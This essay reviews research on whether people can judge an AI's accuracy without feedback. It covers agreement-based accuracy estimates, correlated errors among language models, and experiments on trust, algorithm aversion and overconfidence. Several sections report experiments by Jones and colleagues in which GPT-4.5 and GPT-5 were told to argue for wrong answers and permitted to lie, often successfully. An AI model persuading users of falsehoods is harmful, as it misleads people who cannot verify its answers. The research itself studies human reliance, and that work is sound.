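| First AI and second AI | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying the two products that involve the first AI and dividing by the third gives the square of the first AI's score: 0.16 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 0.64. Its score is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy is 90 per cent. The same steps give 80 per cent for the second AI and 60 per cent for the person. So an overconfident person could use a second AI to discover their own error rate as well as the first AI's. Even without the algebra, if the two AIs agree with each other much more than either agrees with the woman, she has a reason to suspect that she is the least accurate of the three.

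The method needs an outside assumption that the sources are mostly better than guessing. Because it yields squares, the same rates would also fit a person who is right 40 per cent of the time and AIs that are right 10 and 20 per cent of the time. The assumption is usually reasonable but would fail on a set of trick questions.

The method also needs a lot of data when the person is not very accurate. Over 100 questions, chance could easily turn the rate of 0.56 into 0.51. If the other two rates stayed the same, the estimate of the first AI's accuracy would then be 148 per cent.

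Shared errors are a more serious problem, because more data does not remove them. Suppose the two AIs are still right 90 and 80 per cent of the time, but agree on 85 per cent of questions instead of 74. They are then both wrong on 7.5 per cent of questions, compared with 2 per cent if their errors were independent. When the better AI is wrong, the other is also wrong three times in four. The person's errors are still independent of both AIs' errors, so the person's rate of agreement with each AI does not change.

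| | True accuracy | Inferred when the AIs agree on 74% | Inferred when the AIs agree on 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| First AI | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Second AI | 80% | 80% | 86% |

The first AI now appears to be wrong on one question in fifty, when it is really wrong on one in ten. The person looks slightly worse, despite having done nothing different. The three rates can't reveal the mistake, because a set of three accuracies fits them perfectly. A fourth source would give six rates for only four accuracies, so a poor fit could reveal that some errors overlap. But if the AIs all share errors to a similar degree, the six rates can still fit.

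Shared errors also weaken the more ordinary inference that an answer is probably right because two AIs gave it. When these two AIs agree, their answer is right 97 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 91 per cent of the time if they share errors, which is hardly better than the first AI alone.

### How often models share errors

The usual measure of how much two models share errors is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models are wrong on exactly the same questions. In the example with 85 per cent agreement, the correlation is about 0.46. Recent measurements suggest that this figure is realistic for language models.

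In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mixture of standard question sets and found an average error correlation of 0.46. Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (0.46) than between models in the same company's family (0.53). On a harder set of questions, the average correlation was 0.38. Chen also gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of the models failed on the same 17.

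The best models may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better, a two-option question like those in the formula. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each matched the reference answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Hossain and colleagues calculate that the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. If a user applied the three-source method to two such models, each right 92 per cent of the time, it would estimate the accuracy of each at about 97 per cent.

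Among older models, too, the more accurate ones shared more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 by chance. The link between accuracy and shared errors held even after allowing for the models' company and size. Kim and colleagues also used one model to mark another's answers. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. Someone who asks a second assistant to check the first risks having a shared error approved in the same way.

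Models can make the same errors even when they have more options to choose from. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but a user without the answer key could not have told which one.

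Mistakes in an answer key can make models seem to share more errors than they do, because every model that answers a mislabelled question correctly is marked wrong. This matters most for accurate models, which have few real errors to outweigh the false ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checks for this problem in small models' rough numerical estimates, where the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly mislabelled, but removing them changed the average error per question only slightly.

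Correlations between AI models vary with the task and the measure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o (now an old model), Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 over 62 tasks, although eight other models correlated at 0.90 on average. That study measured how far responses drifted, not whether two models get the same questions wrong, so it is weak evidence that Claude and Gemini would make good checks on each other.

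A user looking for a third source may do better with one that is less capable and less similar. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model that is right 92 per cent of the time would appear to be right about 95 per cent of the time if paired with one of these, closer to the truth than 97. But the small models were right only about 66 per cent of the time, so the user would need many more questions. Another person who reads some Hungarian would also make less similar errors, but quite possibly would also be right less often.

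All these correlations come from questions with an answer key, since nobody can count shared errors without one. The correlation could be higher or lower on questions without a key, where users most need to know whether two AIs are making the same mistake.

### Whether people use agreement as evidence

People judge AIs by how often they agree with them, at least in some conditions. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly in the same way. Lu and Yin arranged for the model to match this majority answer on 40, 70 or 100 per cent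 of these cases, and never told participants who was right. The rate of agreement significantly affected how willing participants were to follow the model on the last ten cases.

The idea behind the experiment came from research on advice between people. Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung (2021) proposed that people who get no feedback rely on their own confidence instead, and trust an adviser more for agreeing with them on cases where they feel sure. If confidence tracks accuracy, it makes sense to pay most attention to those cases. By the formula, a person who is right 90 per cent of the time needs 22 questions to tell the two AIs in the first table apart, while one who is right 55 per cent of the time needs about 1,700. According to Jones and colleagues, participants in this line of research could sometimes adapt to an adviser's quality without feedback, for instance when they were much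 more accurate than the adviser, which is when agreement should be most informative.

However, participants' confidence did not always match their accuracy on the speed-dating cases. Most people were confidently wrong on some of the first 20, and on these a participant would have rated the model lower for being right. Lu and Yin warn that people who do not know their own limitations may over-rely on models that share their biases and under-rely on models that could correct them.

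In two further experiments, people did not use agreement as consistently as the formula prescribes. In one, Lu and Yin told participants after the first phase that the model had been right on 50 or 80 per cent of the cases. Reliance then mostly followed that figure, and earlier agreement no longer mattered. In the other, they varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on a case where people felt sure reduced their reliance on the model, but only if they had mostly agreed with it on cases where they also felt sure. By the formula, such a disagreement should count against the model either way.

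*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) seems at first to contradict this. Its 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, with advice from one of two statistical models. On ten hard cases, the experimenters switched between the models so that the advice matched the participant's own prediction nine times, five times or once. The number of matches had virtually no effect on how often participants followed the advice later.

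Participants were right on only 45 per cent of the hard cases, so a model's agreement with them was almost no evidence of its accuracy, and they were right to ignore it. They were right on 73 per cent of the easy cases, but the experimenters did not vary agreement there, so the groups had no planned difference to respond to. The experimenters had also told participants that the model was well calibrated, which gave them another basis for judging it. The two studies are therefore compatible if people give weight to agreement mainly when they feel sure of their own answer.

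In that experiment, participants who got no feedback became more confident in their own predictions when the model agreed with them more often. This added confidence was unjustified on cases where they did worse than a coin toss. Agreement may therefore lead to disuse in a second way, by raising people's confidence in themselves without changing their trust in the AI.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how people use answers from two AIs at once. They ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose from 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. For each decision, a team gave its own answer, saw two AIs' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then settled on a final answer. The teams made 1,440 of these decisions on 420 questions, which the organisers reused across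 games. Teams could see during the tournament which AIs tended to be right, but they had to decide on each question before hearing the correct answer.

When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to an AI's answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent on average. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched 45 per cent of the time, even if one of the AIs was right. These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that teams who were wrong failed to adopt an available correct answer only 3.9 per cent of the time, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

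Agreement between two AIs was a good guide for these teams. When a team changed its answer to one that both AIs had given, the new answer was always right. But this result excludes questions on which the team and both AIs were all wrong.

It is less clear what teams did when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. According to the paper's text, teams then gave up correct answers more than 10 per cent of the time, but its detailed breakdown does not support this. Teams gave up 11 correct answers in total, all in cases where the two AIs disagreed with each other. Teams that started out right never gave up their answer in the 421 cases where the AIs agreed with each other, and in most of those the AIs must have agreed with the team as well. The breakdown does give a rate of 12.9 per cent, but for 62 cases in which neither AI backed the team's correct answer. The tournaments therefore provide almost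 no evidence about how people respond to a shared error, which is the case that matters most if current models share as many errors as the recent studies suggest.

The clearest failures came when an AI shared the team's mistake. In 31 cases, the team started with the same wrong answer as one AI while the other AI was right. Teams missed the correct answer in 20 of these cases (64.5 per cent), about half of all the correct answers they missed. In the 21 cases where they had been confident at the start, they missed it 81 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

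That may be too harsh. By the paper's counts, the team was right in at least 183 cases where one AI agreed with it and the other did not. So when the AIs split this way and one of the two answers was correct, it was the team's about six times out of seven. A team that always kept its answer in that situation would have done well overall, but would still have been wrong in all 31 of the cases that count as failures here.

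## Does trust follow performance when nobody reveals the right answer?

If trust depends on performance, people should come to trust an advisor that is always right more than one that is always wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments in 2026, using the reasoning questions described in the previous section. They varied how often an advisor had been right and whether participants ever learned the correct answers. They registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before looking at the data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

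### Giving an advisor a record

Participants first answered all 30 questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. In the question that only 19 per cent of students got right, a canoe carrying a rock floats in a swimming pool, and someone drops the rock into the water. The question asks whether the water level in the pool rises or falls. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water when it is in the canoe but only its own volume when it is on the bottom, which is less water because rock is denser.

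Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message and answered each one again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers assigned it one of the two answers, instructed it to persuade the participant of that answer, and allowed it to lie. Participants in the first two experiments knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. They could talk for up to five minutes per question, but in the first experiment they stopped after 1.2 minutes and six messages on average.

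In the first four conversations, the advisor established its record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the first two experiments, the participant had already answered all four questions with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. An advisor that was always right or always wrong therefore agreed with two of the participant's answers and disagreed with two, so participants could not judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with them.

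In the fifth conversation the advisor always argued against the participant's answer, and the experimenters recorded whether the participant switched. Some people would have switched anyway because they were unsure, so Jones and colleagues compared the result with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

Here c is the participant's confidence before the conversation, as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone who has no idea switches half the time. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant felt very unsure about. Average confidence on that question in the first experiment was 21 per cent, which gives a baseline of about 40 per cent.

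### With the answers shown

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the final conversation, 95 per cent of those whose advisor had always been right switched to the advisor's answer, compared with 80 per cent of those whose advisor had been right half the time and 61 per cent of those whose advisor had always been wrong. The difference between the first and last groups is statistically significant, but the smaller differences between each of them and the middle group could be due to chance. With feedback, the students adjusted to performance much as operators of the simulated dairy plant did.

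But 61 per cent is a lot of people to follow an advisor that has just been wrong four times out of four. Suppose a student starts by treating every accuracy rate for the advisor as equally likely. Under the rule van Maanen's program used, four wrong answers would put her estimate of its accuracy at 1/6, or 17 per cent. She should then keep her own answer, even to a question she finds hard.

But most students had probably used an AI before, and many may have guessed that they were talking to one. If a student had already seen an AI answer 20 questions and get 18 right, four wrong answers would only lower her estimate of its accuracy to 18/24, or 75 per cent. It would still be sensible for her to follow the advisor on a question she could barely answer herself. Nobody asked the students beforehand how accurate they expected the advisor to be, so the experiment cannot show whether the 61 per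 cent were slow to learn or had good reasons for a high opinion of AI.

A perfect record also made students more likely to accept the advisor's later errors. In the last conversation, the advisor argued for a false answer about half the time. Among the 24 students who heard a false answer from an advisor that had always been right before, 96 per cent accepted it, which was reasonable given the evidence they had. Across all three groups, 51 per cent of students answered the last question correctly before the conversation and 47 per cent did afterwards.

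### With the answers withheld

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but never showed them the correct answers. The advisor's record then made almost no difference. The advisor won the final conversation 90 per cent of the time if it had always been right, 88 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 89 per cent if it had always been wrong.

Because the two experiments took place at different times, the students might have differed in other ways. In Experiment 3, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also dropped the half-right advisor and made students much harder to persuade in the final conversation. The advisor now always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Average confidence on these questions was 95 per cent, and the chance baseline was about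 3 per cent.

| Experiment | Feedback | Switched after an advisor that was always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations) | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (conversations) | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the last row, the advisor that had always been wrong was 10 points more persuasive than the one that had always been right. Those two groups had only 97 students, so the gap could easily be due to chance and isn't evidence that bad advice builds trust. Roughly calculated, the data are consistent with a perfect record lowering persuasion by as much as 30 points or raising it by as much as 10. A small benefit may therefore have gone undetected, but it would be far smaller than the 46-point benefit found when students got feedback.

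About half the students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and instead saw a single line, attributed to an AI assistant, naming one answer as correct. These hints persuaded 17 per cent of students in the final round, compared with 42 per cent for conversations. With feedback, students followed hints more often if earlier ones had been right (25 per cent against 6 per cent). Without it, the advisor's record again made almost no difference (19 per cent against 16 per cent). Feedback had a similar effect whether or not the advisor could argue its case or build rapport. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn whether the advisor's answer is a useful cue, as they might learn whether a barometer is.

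In the four opening conversations of Experiment 2, students without feedback gave in to the advisor in 83 per cent of disagreements if it was always right and 53 per cent if it was always wrong. They were resisting false arguments on questions where they felt sure of themselves. But on the last question, students who had resisted the advisor followed it as readily as everyone else.

Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If so, their caution was partly justified, because 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. A student who disagrees with an advisor about the canoe, and knows that such questions are tricky, cannot be sure which of them is wrong.

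Students' opinions shifted a little even though their behaviour did not, which Lee and See's distinction between attitude and reliance allows for. At the end of Experiment 2, students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often the advisor had said incorrect things. They gave an average of 3.0 to the advisor that was always right and 4.0 to each of the other two.

People also can't count on the truth being more convincing. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which an advisor's record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. They estimated that when participants were 90 per cent confident in their own answer, an AI arguing for the truth had a 17-point advantage over one arguing for a falsehood. When participants were 50 per cent confident, the advantage was about 1 point. The brother might catch a false reading of a verb he learned well, but he would ask about the verbs he is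 unsure of, and on those a good argument for the wrong reading would work about as well as one for the right reading.

### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the advisor from the first conversation, and relied on it less when they saw errors. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the advisor more as it proved itself. In Experiment 1, the half-right advisor won 77 per cent of disagreements in the first conversation and 54 per cent in the fourth. The always-right advisor started at 80 per cent, which left less room to rise, and reached 95 per cent.

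Trust could grow after a perfect record, although it had less room to rise than to fall, so Jones and colleagues' summary that trust is lost rather than gained is slightly too strong. In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5 and always gave feedback, the planned comparison showed no significant rise in reliance after a perfect record. But the first conversations in that comparison included more true claims than the final ones, which inflated the starting point. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added later, showed reliance rising from 74 to 90 per cent.

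People treated much simpler machines in the same way two decades earlier. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students with little experience of an automated decision aid considered it trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they were told why it might err. This explanation made them rely on the aid more, even when they should not have.

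Errors also change trust more than successes do from one trial to the next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found this in 75 people who completed 40 trials of a memory test with an automated aid. Anyone who starts with high trust should react this way, so the difference need not reflect unfairness to machines. For the student from earlier, whose experience amounts to 18 right answers out of 20, one more right answer raises her estimate from 90 to 90.5 per cent, while one wrong answer lowers it to 85.7. The wrong answer changes her estimate nine times as much because it was nine times less likely. If her estimate started at 50 per cent, a success and a failure would change it by the same amount.

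That arithmetic does not explain what happens when a poor aid gets better. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* reports an experiment in which users' trust kept dropping while an aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues found that people adjusted their trust to a system's accuracy, with trust apparently rising above about 70 per cent and falling below it. On that finding, trust should have started to recover once the aid passed 70 per cent, which happened after 120 trials if the rise was steady. A second group started with a perfect aid that declined to 50 per cent. Their trust began high and also fell as the aid got worse.

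Someone who updated on every trial would have noticed the improvement. The users may have stopped paying attention to the aid once they decided it was bad. They may also have become better at the task and needed it less.

Trust does recover in some settings. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) had people use automated driving in a simulator. Their trust fell after a malfunction and recovered as the car drove on without further errors, while drivers given information about the system in advance showed no drop. A driver can see the car staying in its lane, so every uneventful kilometre is evidence that the system works. Someone reading translations she cannot check gets no such evidence, so if her trust falls, later successes cannot restore it.

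### Algorithm aversion

The best-known finding about people and algorithms seems to show the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argued that people forgive their own mistakes more easily than a machine's. For example, a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late will forgive herself, but she might hesitate to use her satnav again if it had made the same mistake.

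In the first of their five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They predicted how well real applicants had gone on to perform, as a percentile among their classmates, from information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model did the same task more accurately. The participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay on ten further applicants. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

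Before choosing, one group made 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. Another saw 15 of the model's predictions with the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen it beat the human forecaster. The other studies, with 206 to 1,036 participants each, found the same pattern when they varied the task and whether the human forecaster was the participant or a stranger.

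The two groups that never saw the model's results were more willing to bet on it. Algorithm aversion, in this sense, is a reaction to feedback, and users who cannot verify a model's answers are in the same position as those two groups if they get no feedback. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers have often cited the 2015 paper as if it were about how much people use algorithms in general. They claim in their own title that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Both findings can be true if this preference lasts until people see an algorithm make mistakes.

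Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues directly compared AI and human advisors. US adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, both instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the advisor's answer 83 per cent of the time when the advisor was the AI and 65 per cent when it was a human. Those figures include conversations in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start. In the final conversations, where the advisor always disagreed, the group results work out at about 71 per cent for the AI and 48 per cent for the humans.

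Participants also held errors against the AI more than against people, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. When advisors were right half the time, the AI persuaded participants in 74 per cent of first disagreements but only 55 per cent of final ones, while the human's rate fell from 50 to 45 per cent. But the AI started from such a high rate that, after two errors in four conversations, it still persuaded people about as often as a human who had made none (51 per cent).

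The content of the messages is a likelier reason for the difference than any extra credit people gave the AI for being an AI. Nobody told participants what kind of advisor they had. Nearly all of those talking to GPT-5 guessed correctly, but 53 per cent of those with a human advisor thought it was an AI, and they were no more likely to be persuaded than those who recognised a human. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and it used mathematics in 59 per cent of conversations, against 13 per cent for humans. The human advisors also often had to defend an answer they had themselves rejected, and they were amateurs, so a physics teacher might have done much better.

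People who prefer an AI's advice do not always act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of £97 to give to charity. Their donations did not differ significantly whether they had talked to an AI, a human or nobody. The paper suggests, as one possible explanation, that AI and human advisors recommended almost the same amount on average, £36.70 and £35.90. That could explain why donations were similar after AI and human advice, but not why neither group differed from people who had no advice. There is also no correct amount to give, and people may defer less to an advisor on what to do with money than on whether the water in a swimming pool rises.

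People still often underuse a machine's advice when it gives only a verdict. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), which tested 127 people on a detection task, found that they used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful, and describes a general tendency towards disuse. The results for the one-line hints in Experiment 3 fit this description. Students who got no feedback and disagreed with a correct hint in the opening rounds switched to it only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent when the AI could argue for the correct answer in conversation. The older research on disuse may therefore be a poor guide to assistants that explain their answers, because explanations persuade people of right and wrong answers alike.

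### Telling error from deceit

The advisor's errors in these experiments were deliberate. After Experiment 1, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the advisor had made errors or had bad information, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for an incorrect answer. The advisor that was always wrong averaged 5.7 for error and 5.9 for deceit, while the one that was right half the time averaged 4.9 for both. The students knew that the advisor was often wrong but could not tell why.

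The two explanations, error and deceit, call for different responses. In Lee and See's terms, an error is a failure of performance, which may be confined to one kind of question. Someone who learns that an assistant is bad at physics can still use it for recipes. Deceit is a failure of purpose, so it gives reason to doubt everything the assistant says, including what it got right, since a deceiver may tell the truth for a while to win trust.

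Students who got feedback could have found a hint of deception in the pattern of errors. An honest advisor that guessed between two options would be wrong four times in a row only one time in sixteen. But the questions mislead most people, so an honest advisor that shared the popular misconceptions could also have been wrong every time. Students without feedback had even less evidence. In Experiment 2, they thought the always-wrong advisor was less likely to have made errors than the half-right one. But in Experiment 3, they rated the always-wrong advisor as more deceptive than the always-right one, so something in the conversations may have revealed the deception.

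### From five conversations to everyday use

Researchers in these experiments told the assistant which answer to defend, whereas people normally ask an assistant for its own best answer. An assistant that is honestly mistaken might hedge or contradict itself in ways that warn its user. Across the first three experiments and the GPT-5 experiment combined, GPT-4.5 gave up in 8 per cent of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood. It gave up 54 per cent of the time on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size each day, where simple arithmetic shows that the false answer is wrong. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 did so most often. A newer model may therefore give users fewer of these warnings.

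The questions also gave participants little to judge the advice by. In 2000 Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events and gave them estimates from advisors. People adapted to the quality of the advice without feedback, perhaps because a bad estimate can be visibly bad. People can tell that an advisor who dates the US constitution to 1450 is unreliable, but not that an advisor has picked the wrong one of two plausible options. Many answers from AI systems are more like the dates, because their errors can be visible to someone who doesn't know the right answer. The woman reads no Hungarian, but she would be suspicious of a translation in which the grandmother sells a house to a cousin who turns out, two lines later, not to have been born yet.

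Other features of the design may have exaggerated how easily people were led. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they had little reason to argue for long. The experimenters measured answers immediately and did not check whether participants still held them a week later. All the evidence on what happens without feedback comes from undergraduates at one American university, since the older online sample always got feedback. Five conversations in one session are also a poor substitute for the hundreds a regular user has over a year, when some answers will turn out to be wrong in ways that even an inattentive person notices.

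How much those extra conversations help depends on how often people find out the right answer. Jones and colleagues cite figures showing that, by 2025, more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, mostly to ask for information or practical guidance, and that about 30 per cent of their messages related to paid work. The figures don't measure how often people check the answers.

Suppose a user checks one answer in ten, chosen at random, and always recognises an error when she checks. On average, she will accept nine wrong answers before she catches one. Accuracy affects only how long this takes. If the assistant is wrong 20 per cent of the time, she will catch her first error after about 50 answers, and if it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, after about 500. Until then, every answer she checks will be correct, which will confirm her high opinion of the assistant. She could do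 better by checking answers that look suspicious, but that would help only with noticeable errors, and the students in Experiment 2 had trouble noticing errors on the questions they knew least about.

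## Do people know how much they know compared with an AI?

To choose between his own reading and the assistant's, the brother has to estimate how often each is right. Researchers have studied this comparison by asking people to guess their own score and an AI's on the same questions.

### Guessing one's own score and the AI's

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. Each set covered art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, participants guessed how many questions they had got right. Half also guessed another person's score, and the other half guessed the score of an "AI system". Two-thirds of the participants then saw both true scores, and the rest never did.

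A guessed score can mean different things. Someone who thinks the AI got 5 out of 12 may consider the AI weak or the questions hard. To separate the two, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who have taken tests of different difficulty. Its basic equation is

score = f(a − d)

where a is ability, d is the difficulty of the set, and f turns the difference into a score between 0 and 12, with some random noise. Fitted to guessed scores instead of real ones, the equation gives the ability and difficulty that people perceive. Suppose one participant guesses that the AI got 11 on the first set and 8 on the second, and another guesses 8 and 5. Both guesses fall by 3, so the model treats the second set as one that people think is harder for the AI. The first participant's guesses are 3 higher on both sets, so the model gives that participant a higher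 opinion of the AI's ability.

Participants who never saw the true scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they also lowered their estimate of the other person's score, but hardly changed their estimate of the AI's.

Seeing the scores improved participants' guesses, mostly within the first four to six sets. The experimenters had chosen language models that were about as accurate as the people on each topic, so the guesses for the two should have converged. But after 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. Feedback improved their ratings of themselves even less. Some participants judged a person or an AI that scored about 3 points lower than the average participant, and at the end they still rated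 themselves about equal to it. People who make this mistake will too often follow a source less accurate than they are.

Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected skill in one topic to predict skill in another much more strongly for the AI than for a person. Their guesses for each topic stayed too close to the AI's overall average. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had too little functional specificity. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because Kelly and colleagues chose a model for each topic to match the scores of real people. The "AI system" was therefore a combination of models with a human pattern of strengths. Participants who expected one machine to have one general level of ability were wrong about this combination, but might have been less wrong about a real assistant.

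These results date from January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and the models were variants of UnifiedQA and a prompting method called Zero-shot-CoT, both long outdated. An expected lead of 3 points could now be too small, because an AI that got all 12 questions right would beat anyone who scored below 9 by more than that. Jones and colleagues found high starting trust in 2026, which suggests that people still expect a lot of AI, but they did not ask participants to guess its score.

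*You Complete Me*, a series of online experiments, gives a more favourable picture of what people notice. Participants identified objects with the help of an AI assistant whose expertise ranged from the same as theirs to fully complementary, meaning that it knew what they did not. They could tell when the assistant was an expert and when it was not, even within a single task, and they adjusted how much they relied on it in a way that improved the team's results. The two studies are compatible if people see which way an AI's abilities differ from their own but underestimate by how much. The task may also matter, since recognising that a suggested name fits an object is often easier than coming up with the name.

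### People who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports a study of how misjudging one's own performance affects reliance on an AI. The 249 participants were given hard logic questions, each with a short passage and four options. They answered each question, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants guessed how many of their final answers were correct.

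| Participants' view of their own score | Final answers that were correct | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 45% | 32% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% |
| Too low | 72% | 50% |

The 101 people who overrated themselves would have scored 67 per cent by copying the AI every time, much better than they did. He and colleagues conclude that overrating themselves leads people to use the AI too little, and connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who do worst at a task overrate themselves the most. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that in Justin Kruger and David Dunning's original studies, the lowest-scoring quarter of students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. He and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with 73 per cent of the 63 lowest scorers overrating themselves, compared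 with 11 per cent of the 63 highest.

Some of this pattern comes from the limited range of possible scores. Someone who gets none of the six questions right cannot underestimate their score, and the reverse is true for someone who gets all six right. Even if everyone guessed at random, low scorers would overestimate themselves more often than high scorers.

A bigger problem with the conclusion about reliance is that participants rated their final answers, which they gave after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose two people each think they got four right. One copied the AI and did get four right, so she counts as accurate. The other rejected good advice and got two right, so he counts as overrating himself. Their self-ratings are the same, and rejecting the advice is what put him in the overconfident group. The experiment therefore shows that overrating oneself and rejecting good advice are correlated,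 but not that the first causes the second. The causal claim is still plausible, because anyone who thinks they are better than the AI has a reason to ignore it. A cleaner test would have asked participants to rate themselves before they saw any advice.

About half the participants then had a tutorial on four more questions, which showed them the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. Their guesses about their own scores became more accurate, with the average error falling from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But the effect on their answers seemed to depend on whether they had overrated or underrated themselves before the tutorial. Those who had overrated themselves went from 46 per cent correct to 51, a change that could be due to chance, while those who had underrated themselves fell from 73 per cent to 55.

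He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the second group too sure of themselves, or put them off the AI by showing them its mistakes. Luck is a simpler explanation. People who score higher than they expected have often been lucky, and people who score lower have often been unlucky, so both groups should move back towards the average on the next six questions. Both did move towards the overall average of 57 per cent. The before-and-after figures cover only people who took the tutorial, so its effect cannot be separated from this drift. When He and colleagues compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

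### Correcting self-confidence

In three studies, Ma, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Really Sure?*, 2024) tried to correct people's confidence in their own judgement. Participants looked at a person's age, job, education and other details, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 50 to 100 per cent.

Ma and colleagues measured how well people's self-confidence matched their accuracy. They grouped predictions of similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the percentage that were right. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of ten predictions and 60 per cent sure of ten others, and gets six right in each group. The errors are 30 points and 0, so the average error is 15. In the first study, with 94 participants, people with larger errors tended to reject the AI's advice more often when it was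 right (disuse) and follow it more often when it was wrong (misuse). The correlations were moderate, at 0.40 for disuse and 0.34 for misuse.

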